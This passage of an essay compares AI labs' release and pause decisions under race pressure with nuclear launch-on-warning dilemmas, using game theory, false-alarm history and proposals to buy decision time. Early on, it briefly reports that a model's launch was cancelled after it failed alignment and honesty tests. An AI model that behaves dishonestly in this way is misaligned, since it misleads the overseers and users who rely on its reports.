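# How AI release and pause decisions can withstand the time pressure of a race

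## How can a race push out careful decisions?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and each has to decide how far and how fast to take the next one. Deciding well takes time because staff have to test the model, argue about the results and sometimes fix the problems they find. A company that takes this time risks falling behind rivals who are building similar models. Time pressure arises when events or a rival leave less time than a careful decision needs.

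Scholars of nuclear strategy have studied this problem since the 1950s. They have asked how leaders can avoid a disastrous choice when a warning of attack, possibly a false one, leaves them minutes to respond. They developed much of the theory of why two sides may both rush even though both would rather wait.

### What a developer decides, and who decides it

A company makes at least four choices about a frontier model: whether to train it, whether to let its own staff use it, whether to release it and whether to pause. Releasing a model means giving people outside the company full or partial access to it. Pausing means temporarily halting training, internal use or release.

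OpenAI made three release or pause decisions in about six weeks of 2026. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to users in phases, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. By the end of that month it had canceled the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

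A company's own executives usually make release and pause decisions under a safety framework, which is a published policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. Approval under that framework can also cover further development and internal use, so the company may face a hard choice well before any launch date.

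At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, after they approve a risk report. But the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks that other developers create anyway. This is a modest safeguard against race pressure, since directors and trustees see the same competition as the executives.

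### A missile's flight time and a rival's launch date

A rival can shorten the time for a decision without changing the model under review. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", putting off other projects to focus staff and computing power on ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by bringing GPT-5.2's launch forward from later in December, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied this, telling reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Selected customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI finished it before the code red.

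That timing is good evidence that Google's launch did not cause OpenAI to build GPT-5.2, but weaker evidence about whether it affected the launch date, which was the subject of TechRadar's report. A company can still release a finished model a week or two sooner than planned, and a last round of tests may take that long.

By contrast, leaders facing a missile attack don't have to guess the flight time, because physics determines it. A warhead fired from another continent takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Leaders may still doubt whether the warning is real. Under launch on warning, the practice of firing one's own missiles before any incoming warhead lands, they must make the whole decision within the flight time.

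A developer who hurries to beat a rival's expected launch is acting on a guess about the rival's plans. The rival may launch earlier or later than expected, and acting on the guess may itself change the rival's plans. If one company speeds up because it expects the other to launch in March, the other may hear of it and aim for February. Anthropic's policy also relies on a guess about competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

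A deadline based on beliefs about a rival is in one respect easier to deal with than a physical one. Evidence about the rival's intentions, or an agreement with the rival, can move or remove an expected release date, whereas a missile's flight time is fixed. The consequences of missing the deadline also differ. A state that waits too long may lose the missiles it meant to fire, while a developer that releases second loses customers and perhaps influence, though how much is open to dispute.

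### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines how two sides who both want peace could reason their way into war. The chapter version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first even if he doesn't want to.

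Crisis stability means that neither side has a reason to act first out of fear that the other will. It depends on both the payoffs and how far each side trusts the other to hold back.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that is ready except for its last safety tests. Each can wait (finish the tests) or act (release now). The table below shows A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles exchanged. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

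| | B waits | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10 | 0 |
| A acts | 8 | 4 |

A does best if both wait. If A releases early while B waits, A gains customers but has a half-tested product, so it does a little worse than if both had waited. If both rush, both have half-tested products and neither has a lead. A does worst if it is still testing when B launches.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B waits. On average, waiting is then worth 10*p* to A, and acting is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*. Waiting is at least as good as acting only if 10*p* ≥ 4 + 4*p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

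That is a high threshold. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will wait. Waiting is then worth 6 to A and releasing is worth 6.4, so A releases. If B reasons the same way about A, both release and each gets 4, although each would have preferred that both wait and get 10. Neither is greedy or mistaken about its own interests. Each releases because it fears that the other will, and the fear proves correct because both have it.

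Suppose the last payoff rises from 0 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. Perhaps customers have contracts that keep them from leaving at once, or the late model is good enough to win them back. Waiting is now worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 7*p*, and it matches acting when 3 + 7*p* = 4 + 4*p*. The threshold for waiting falls to *p* = 1/3. With *p* still at 60 per cent, waiting is worth 7.2 and acting is worth 6.4, so A finishes its tests. It does so because it has less to lose if it is wrong about B, not because it trusts B more.

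In Schelling's general form of this rule, the odds that the rival will act must stay below the loss from acting needlessly divided by the loss from failing to act when it was necessary. In the first version of the example, this ratio is (10 − 8) to (4 − 0), or 1 to 2, so the chance that B rushes must stay below one in three. In the second, the ratio is 2 to 1, so the chance must stay below two in three.

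By the same formula, another remedy is to make a successful surprise less rewarding. If the payoff for acting first against a waiting rival is 6 instead of 8, with the last payoff back at 0, the bar drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Schelling concluded that a side may benefit from reducing its own capacity for surprise, provided the other side can see that it has done so. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

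### Sudden shifts and false alarms

In Schelling's basic model, mutual fear leads to attack suddenly, at a threshold, rather than gradually. Schelling assumed that each side has some known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, and asked what two calculating players would do. With his payoffs, both held back when the chance was 20 per cent on each side, and both attacked when it was 80 per cent. The threshold was 50 per cent, and once either side's chance crossed it, attack by both became certain. The two developers also face a threshold. A makes the same decision whether it puts the chance that B will be patient at 70 or 95 per cent, but its decision changes when that estimate falls from 67 to 66 per cent. A race could therefore look calm for a long time until a single rumour changes the developers' decisions.

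Schelling did find that imperfect warning can lead to gradual escalation. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. With the same equipment, the crew can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. A side that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it responds, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and fire. That gives the other side good reason to be more afraid and to demand less evidence too.

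Developers look for signs of a rival's launch, such as hiring, leaks and teasing posts on social media. A company that fears being late will treat weaker signs as proof that a launch is imminent. Schelling noticed that an agreement to be less jumpy is hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see how long each side would wait to be sure. They also can't see how much evidence of danger a developer would require before holding a model back.

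### When trust does not help

The analysis so far assumes that a developer would rather wait if it knew its rival would wait. Suppose instead that acting first against a waiting rival yields 12, more than the 10 for waiting together, and the other payoffs are as they were at the start. Acting is then worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 8*p*, and waiting is worth 10*p*, so acting is better by 4 − 2*p*, which is at least 2. Even if A is certain that B will wait, A gets 12 by releasing and 10 by waiting. Raising the payoff for waiting while the rival acts from 0 to 3 narrows the gap to 1 + *p*, but acting is still better, so both sides act and get 4 each.

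This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story of two prisoners who are questioned separately. Each does better by accusing the other, whatever the other does, but if both accuse, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Reassuring A that B will wait reduces A's incentive to act but doesn't remove it. With the last payoff at 0, A gains 4 by acting if B is sure to act and still gains 2 if B is sure to wait. Only different payoffs, or an agreement that binds both, can get them to the payoff of 10.

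People in the industry often describe their position in these terms. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, saying that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits the first table equally well, because a developer who waits alone gets 0 there too. A prisoner's dilemma differs in that a developer would go ahead even if it knew its rival was waiting.

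Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question this assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They argue that people who want their country to race for AGI in effect see a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. They dispute this ranking, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would also harm the winner, such as loss of control over the AI and preventive war, and that winning may not bring the dominance its advocates expect. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think that a country can influence what its opponent does. If they are right, acting first is worth less than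 it seems, and if it is worth less than waiting together, it matters again whether the countries trust each other to wait.

Developers' statements lean the same way. Altman said that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest, and Anthropic commits to keeping stricter safeguards when it can be confident that other developers are doing so. These statements are weak evidence, because a company that planned to break away would also have good reason to make them. The answer probably also depends on the model. A few months' lead in office software may fade, but a lead in recursive self-improvement, where AI models repeatedly help to build more capable models, might grow, and so would the temptation to break away.

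### Three ways to protect the decision

Pre-commitment is a promise or rule made before a crisis that limits what a decision-maker may do during it. Schelling gives the example of someone who burns the bridges behind him so that he cannot retreat from an enemy. A developer's promise to hold back can make a rival think the developer is more likely to wait, if the rival believes the promise. Rivals may have reason to doubt such promises, because Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026, citing the danger of falling behind, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

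A circuit breaker is a stop that takes effect when a condition chosen in advance, called the trigger, is met. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading after a steep fall in prices, so that nobody has to argue for a halt during a panic.

A decision delay is a rule or capability that allows or forces a decision-maker to wait before acting. Schelling saw the need for one even in the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that a binding agreement could rescue the players, but only if play were "forcibly postponed" to give them a chance to reach it.

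## Why do critics call launch on warning dangerous?

Schelling's remedy of postponing play is hardest to apply when a missile may already be in the air. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, some 25 years after the Cold War ended, the United States and Russia each still kept roughly 900 nuclear warheads on missiles that crews could fire within minutes. About half of the American warheads were on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. Russia knows where the silos are, so a surprise attack could destroy missiles before the president could fire them. Under launch on warning, the president would fire them before the incoming warheads landed.

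The American government calls its version of launch on warning "launch under attack" and describes it as a response to warnings from several independent sensors. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, points out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers "launch under attack" misleading because nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until a warhead explodes.

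### Half an hour, minute by minute

The table below gives a timeline for a Russian ICBM attack on the United States. The steps up to the president's briefing and the 12-minute limit on the decision come from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The other times are calculated by subtracting from a 30-minute flight.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The missiles leave Russia |
| By 3 | American sensors detect them |
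| By 6 or 7 | Warning crews judge whether the alarm is genuine and pass it up |
| About 8 | Senior officers confer and brief the president for a minute at most |
| 8 to 20 | The president decides |
| 20 to 30 | Officers send the order and crews fire the missiles |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

The president has at most twelve minutes to decide, less any time the senior officers spend conferring. Ford (2010), a former American nonproliferation envoy, reaches a similar figure in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* by counting back from the impact. He allows about 20 minutes between the warning centre's briefing and the first explosions, and sets aside five to ten of them for sending the order and firing, which leaves perhaps ten for the decision.

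Estimates differ most over the last step. Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives two minutes for launching land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. In the 1970s, analysts at the missile maker McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes for the land-based ones: four to transmit the order and 11 for crews to receive, decode, authenticate and carry it out. Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer at the time and later became the policy's most persistent critic, told the National Security Archive that it took three minutes at most. If the president's time starts at minute 8, a 15-minute launch leaves seven minutes for the decision and a three-minute launch leaves 19. The missiles also have to get clear of their silos before the warheads arrive. Analysts at the RAND research institute estimated in 1975 that the missiles would be at high altitude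 about seven minutes after the president's decision, which would leave 15 minutes to decide.

If a submarine attacks from close to the coast, the president may have no time to decide whether to launch. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that the president would have between zero and 20 minutes. Defense officials studied the submarine case in 1981 and estimated that 3.5 minutes would pass between the first missile breaking the surface and strikes on the command system. They found no combination of equipment and procedure that was fast enough. Michael Hayden, a retired general, described the arrangement as "not designed to debate the decision", as quoted at the start of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016).

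### Why presidents kept the option

One argument for launch on warning is that it could deter a Soviet surprise attack on American missile silos. A Soviet planner had to consider that the missiles might be launched before his warheads arrived half an hour later. The warheads would then hit empty silos while the American missiles were on their way to the Soviet Union. In about 1970 Harold Brown, then an arms-control negotiator, argued that this prospect would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. As President Carter's defense secretary, he supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the nuclear war plan.

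Some officials thought that Soviet doubt about whether the United States would fire on warning would alone deter an attack. At a White House meeting in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow guessing. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought that looking irrational on the matter was not a disadvantage. President Reagan made this ambiguity official in National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13). The United States was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it was to keep Soviet planners in "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. The directive required bombers, which a president can call back, unlike missiles, to be ready to take off on warning.

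Ford describes the result as an option without a policy. He thinks critics who speak of a "hair trigger" and officials who deny it are often making different claims. The critics mean that the missiles are ready to fire, and the officials mean that nobody has decided in advance to fire them.

The strategist Herman Kahn doubted that the threat would deter at all. An enemy might find a way to fool the sensors, or might not believe that a president would start a nuclear war over what could be an error. He called such quick-reaction schemes a façade in which "the buttons are not really connected". The threat is more convincing if the president seems willing to fire on uncertain evidence, but a president who really is willing is more likely to fire by mistake.

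### Objections inside the government

Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, was an early opponent of launch on warning. A witness to one meeting recalled him saying that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a hawkish arms-control negotiator, said the practice would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he thought vulnerable silos might force the country to adopt it.

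Pentagon analysts examined the option in 1978 for Carter's review of nuclear strategy. They accepted that a credible ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders less sure that a first strike would succeed. But they rejected relying on it to keep the ICBM force effective if deterrence failed. The president and every possible successor would have to know the warning system thoroughly and be ready to decide very quickly. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass at once to a survivor who knew the system equally well. The president could decide in a few minutes, they wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

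Lieutenant Colonel William Odom of the White House national security staff tried to get the option cancelled in the autumn of 1979. The warning system, he wrote, was "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missiles had begun. He also thought the planners had chosen targets badly, since many of the missiles would fly to silos the Soviets had just emptied. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, blast and radiation from the first American warheads could destroy the ones arriving behind them. Odom addressed his memo to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive thinks it probably went no further. Planners had put the option into the war plan that October, and during the 1980s they expanded it to include bombers and submarine missiles.

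A better target list and better sensors would each have addressed a different part of the criticism in Odom's memo. But the Pentagon analysts' main complaint was how little time the president had to decide, and neither improvement would have given him more than a few minutes.

Blair argued that the option to launch on warning tended to become the policy, whatever presidents intended. Military planners had to guarantee damage to a long list of targets, but an enemy attack would destroy many of the missiles and much of the communications network they needed. Launching before the warheads landed was the obvious way to meet the requirement, so planners built their procedures around it. Lee Butler, who headed Strategic Air Command in the early 1990s, agreed that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived. Blair conceded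 that the final choice would still be the president's.

### Would enough missiles survive?

Critics say that the president can wait because a large force would survive an attack. Montoya and Kemp tested this by simulating four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, running each 10,000 times. They made the attacks unrealistically effective by assuming that no Russian missile failed or strayed and no warhead disrupted another. When Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, about 205 American missiles survived. When it fired every ballistic missile it had deployed, about 102 survived. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines and hundreds more for its bombers.

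They then compared these numbers with the missiles' likely targets. By their count, 300 of the 400 ICBMs would be assigned to Russia's silos and its missile, bomber and submarine bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, most of those 300 would have nothing worth hitting, and the 102 surviving ICBMs could cover the targets assigned to the other 100. The numbers match closely only if Russia fires everything. After a smaller attack, Russia would still have loaded missiles, and the United States would have fewer ICBMs to aim at them. Even then, about 200 ICBMs and the submarines could do enormous damage, so this weakens the comparison more than the claim that Russia would face retaliation.

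Montoya and Kemp also argue that the president would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so the option to launch early adds launches only when the warning is false. Their argument holds if the president, or a successor, can still send orders after the attack. Blair's work casts doubt on this, because he thought the command network was more vulnerable than the missiles. In 2015, however, the State Department said that the command system and the submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and allow a devastating response. The Biden administration said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that the United States did not rely on launching under attack to ensure a credible response, but it kept the capability.

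### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, weeks after Odom complained about the warning system, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles approaching. A training tape of a simulated attack was running on a live computer. ICBM crews received an alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. After six minutes, NORAD's radar sites had reported that they were detecting nothing, and officials decided that no immediate action was necessary. The National Security Archive also credits the warning satellites with helping to show that the alarm was false.

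Six minutes is longer than the three or four that warning crews are supposed to take. The Union of Concerned Scientists also cites a report that crews needed eight minutes in two American false alarms and lost their posts as a result. In a real attack, an assessment that took eight minutes instead of four would have cut the president's time from 12 minutes to eight.

On 3 June 1980 a computer chip failed, and NORAD's screens showed 200 incoming missiles where they should have shown 000. Bomber crews started their engines and the airborne command post prepared to take off. Commanders suspended the alert when the warning systems produced no further evidence of an attack. The faulty chip caused at least one more false alarm before technicians traced the problem.

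The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time. Relations with the United States were already tense, and earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing nearly 300 people. A new warning satellite system registered sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds as five American missiles. Checks showed that the satellite was working properly, so the rules required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. With only minutes to decide, he told his commanders that the alarm was false without yet knowing that it was. He acted partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles.

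The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that another officer might have made a tragic decision, though Petrov was deciding whether to report an attack, and his superiors would still have had to order a launch. Blair thought launching on warning suited the Soviet leaders poorly because they were used to deciding collectively. Petrov certainly spared them from having to decide within a few minutes, on bad information, in a month when they had reason to believe a warning of attack.

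On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar picked up a rocket off the coast of Norway. Its upper stages matched the speed and height of an American Trident submarine missile, and its path would have suited an attempt to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Russia put its nuclear forces on full alert, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used for launch orders. Russian satellites showed no further launches, and relations with the United States were good, so the leaders concluded that the alarm was false. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the flight in advance.

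### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good warning system may produce mostly false alarms. If a real attack came once in 1,000 years and a serious false alarm once a year, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. Both rates are assumptions, though the second has some support. A White House analyst wrote early in the Nixon administration that a new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) reports that NORAD had six false alarms between 1978 and 1980.

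Over 1,000 years there would be one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real would be 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

A second sensor that always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms would confirm the one real attack and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. Ten of the 11 confirmed alarms would still be false, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would be about 9 per cent, which is about 90 times higher than with the first sensor alone. For that chance to reach 99 per cent, the second sensor could wrongly confirm only about one false alarm in 100,000.

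A third sensor of the same quality would raise the figure to about 91 per cent, but only if the three make their errors independently. The events of 1979 and 1980 suggest that even systems measuring different things may not do so. The training tape simulated the data that would confirm an attack, and one bad chip can corrupt what every sensor appears to show. The McDonnell Douglas analysts had assumed that such systems would make independent errors, and called the chance of two giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal". If five of the 1,000 false alarms came from a shared fault that made every sensor appear to confirm an attack, the chance that an alarm confirmed by three sensors was real would fall from 91 per cent to about 16 per cent. Adding more sensors behind the same fault would barely help. In 1979 NORAD bypassed the tape's false data by contacting the radar sites directly.

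The assumed rate of attack matters just as much. In a severe crisis, a leader might put the chance of an attack that year at one in ten instead of one in 1,000. With two sensors, a confirmed alarm would then be real about 91 per cent of the time, on the same evidence. Taking a warning more seriously in a crisis is reasonable, but it makes the leader's own guess about the enemy nearly decisive, and fear may have inflated that guess. Petrov used different evidence, the size of the reported attack. A real first strike would almost certainly involve far more than five missiles, so the small number made the alarm much less likely to be real.

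Schelling's comparison of the two possible losses shows how likely an attack must be before launching makes sense. Launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. If Montoya and Kemp are right, waiting during a real attack would mean losing half to three-quarters of the silo missiles but keeping the submarines. The first loss is many times larger than the second, so the odds that the attack is real would have to be many to one, far higher than one to ten.

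Marsh, a naval officer who modelled the warning system for a master's thesis, thought some earlier calculations exaggerated the danger. They counted every NORAD launch-evaluation conference as a false alarm, although many of the launches were missile tests. One model assumed that the United States would retaliate automatically if it could not resolve an alarm in time. Marsh replied that people make judgements at several points in the process. She treated launch under attack as a separate, more cautious policy and found accidental war "not very probable" under it, but significantly more likely under launch on warning. Her result supports requiring better evidence before a launch, though she recognised the same trade-off between errors that Schelling's radar crew faced.

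### Did the system work, or was it luck?

No false alarm has led to a launch. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents in *The Limits of Safety*, calls the problem of interpreting this record "the catch 22 of close calls". Each close call may show that the safeguards catch errors as designed, or it may have ended well only by luck, in which case a false alarm will eventually lead to a launch.

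A short run of successes can't show that the risk is low. If each of NORAD's six false alarms had carried a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance that all six ended safely. With a 1 per cent risk each, that chance would have been 94 per cent. The record fits the smaller risk better, but it is also compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly accept. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes a similar point with the space shuttle. Before the *Challenger* explosion of 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers said 1 in 100. In all, the shuttle had two fatal accidents in 135 flights.

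Sagan therefore looked at how the system was built, comparing two schools of thought about dangerous organisations. One holds that backup equipment, training and a strong safety culture can make even a very complex operation reliable. The other, which follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly for people to improvise. Sagan judged that Perrow's account fitted nuclear warning and command better. As Ford summarises him, the American system became more tightly coupled after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as the military added better sensors, computers and the ability to launch on warning. On this view, extra safeguards can backfire because they add complexity and can hide faults.

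The four alarms support both readings. In 1979 and 1980, other sensors contradicted the faulty computers, as backup equipment is meant to do. In 1983, the alarm stopped because an officer departed from the procedure. The timing also helped, because the NORAD tape ran when relations with Moscow were fairly calm, a few weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The same six-minute alarm a few months later, or in September 1983, would have put far more strain on everyone involved.

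### Putting people in the president's chair

Few people have ever held the authority to launch, and none has had to use it under attack. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, to see what others would do in that position. They ran it between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and Washington-based policy professionals, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped design the simulation. The work consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of what participants did and of interviews with them afterwards. Neither the project page nor the description of the data gives the number of participants.

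In a virtual reality simulation, each participant plays the US president. An alarm sounds, an officer leads the participant to a secure room, and a 15-minute countdown begins. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons on US* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes Strategic Command warning that "we will lose our entire ICBM force" unless the president decides before time runs out. The military offers three attack plans, with expected deaths ranging from 5 million to 45 million, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. If the participant hesitates, a voice insists on an answer.

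Two-thirds of the participants launched even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false, Weiner said in an interview reported in Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*. While the study was still under way, Kütt said in a newspaper report, reprinted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said in the same report that many wished they knew more but felt that they had to decide anyway. She and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would weigh the choice as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes.

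The result is suggestive, but it can't predict what a real president would do. The participants knew that nobody would die, and students haven't spent years thinking about the presidency. Without the number of participants, we also can't tell how precise the two-thirds figure is. The simulation does show how much the presentation may matter. The warning about losing the whole ICBM force is much bleaker than Montoya and Kemp's estimate that a quarter to a half of the missiles would survive even a very effective attack. A participant who believed the warning had a stronger reason to fire than that estimate gives.

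The list of options may also have had an effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with 2,957 Americans about a war with Iran. The experiments concerned first use of nuclear weapons and had no countdown, so they are relevant to the effect of the options but not of time pressure. Some respondents first chose between continuing a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians. The researchers then added a strike that would kill 100,000, and 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to this smaller strike, which now looked like the lesser evil. The comparison had the opposite effect on 59 respondents, who had first chosen a nuclear strike but gave it up after seeing both strikes side by side.

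In retaliation scenarios, people also seem more likely to retaliate when restraint isn't listed as an option. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when given that option, and that most choose some form of retaliation when they are not.

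## How have nuclear planners tried to buy time?

Because no president can lengthen the countdown that participants in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation faced, planners have tried either to reduce what a president loses by waiting until it ends or to make it impossible to fire before then.

### Forces that survive an attack

An enemy can't find a missile submarine on patrol, so the president loses little by waiting to fire its missiles. Bombers at known bases are easier to hit, but with enough warning their crews can fly them elsewhere. Missiles in silos (ICBMs) can't be moved, and *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the president would feel pressure to fire early mainly with these. It finds that the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. If Russia aimed at a handful of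 silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other ICBMs.

American governments have also made the silos matter less. They moved a larger share of warheads to submarines and cut each ICBM's load to a single warhead, so an attacker gains less by destroying a missile. The Obama administration considered mobile ICBMs to give the president more time, but settled on a silo-based replacement for the existing missiles.

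Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their use. Ford recounts Blair's estimate that, in the early 1970s, at least twice as many American weapons would probably have survived an attack as commanders could still have controlled. The United States tried to address this with Sanguine, a network of buried antennas and transmitters in concrete capsules for communicating with submerged submarines. But the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to its missiles, and the United States cancelled the project when it seemed that no such network could survive a full attack.

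Ford thought smaller arsenals had made the task more realistic. In 2010 the United States and Russia were about to limit themselves to 1,550 deployed warheads each, down from Cold War stockpiles of tens of thousands. For the first time in decades, a president might then be able to "ride out" an attack (absorb it and respond afterwards). The treaty that set the limit has since expired, so this advantage may not last.

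Ford also favoured missile defences. A country that can shoot down a few missiles has less reason to fire back when its sensors show a few. But a defence good enough to stop every missile might tempt the country to attack first.

### An order that takes effect later

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, thinks a president warned of a nuclear attack has too few choices. The president can fire at once or do nothing, and either may be a disaster if it is unclear whether the warning is real. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposes another option, which he calls "decide under attack". The president would order a response that starts a few hours later, using submarine missiles, any surviving ICBMs and bombers that take off immediately. The president would cancel the order if the alarm proved false, and the forces would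 carry it out if the president died in a real attack.

| President's choice | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | The United States retaliates | The United States starts a nuclear war |
| Do nothing | The president may die before ordering a response | The country has a close call |
| Order a delayed response | The United States retaliates even if the president dies | The president cancels the order |

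The president would need working communications to cancel the order only if the alarm were false, and in that case no warheads would have damaged the network. In a real attack, the forces would already have the order. The president could still change it if the network survived. A president who was certain of the attack could also choose to fire immediately.

Winnefeld concedes that the scheme could fail if, after a false alarm and a delayed order, the president lost the whole command network or became incapacitated with no successor at hand. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, which is reasonable if the events are independent. If the chance of losing contact in any few hours is 1 in 10,000, for example, then 1 in 10,000 delayed orders given after a false alarm would go ahead by mistake.

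But Winnefeld also says that a cyberattack could cause a false warning, and an attacker capable of that might also be able to cut the president's communications. To use invented figures, if such an attacker caused one false alarm in 100 and cut communications in half of those cases, about one delayed order in 200 would go ahead by mistake. The scheme's safety therefore depends on keeping the warning system and the cancellation channel separate.

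The delay has to come before launch because missiles can't turn back. Some people have proposed fitting missiles with self-destruct devices, which the Soviet Union used on submarine missiles in case they strayed off course. Ford notes that an enemy would try to imitate the destruct signal, and that a country that saw the missiles coming might fire back before they blew up. Delaying the launch order avoids the second problem because no missiles are in the air during the delay.

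### Hotlines and shared warnings

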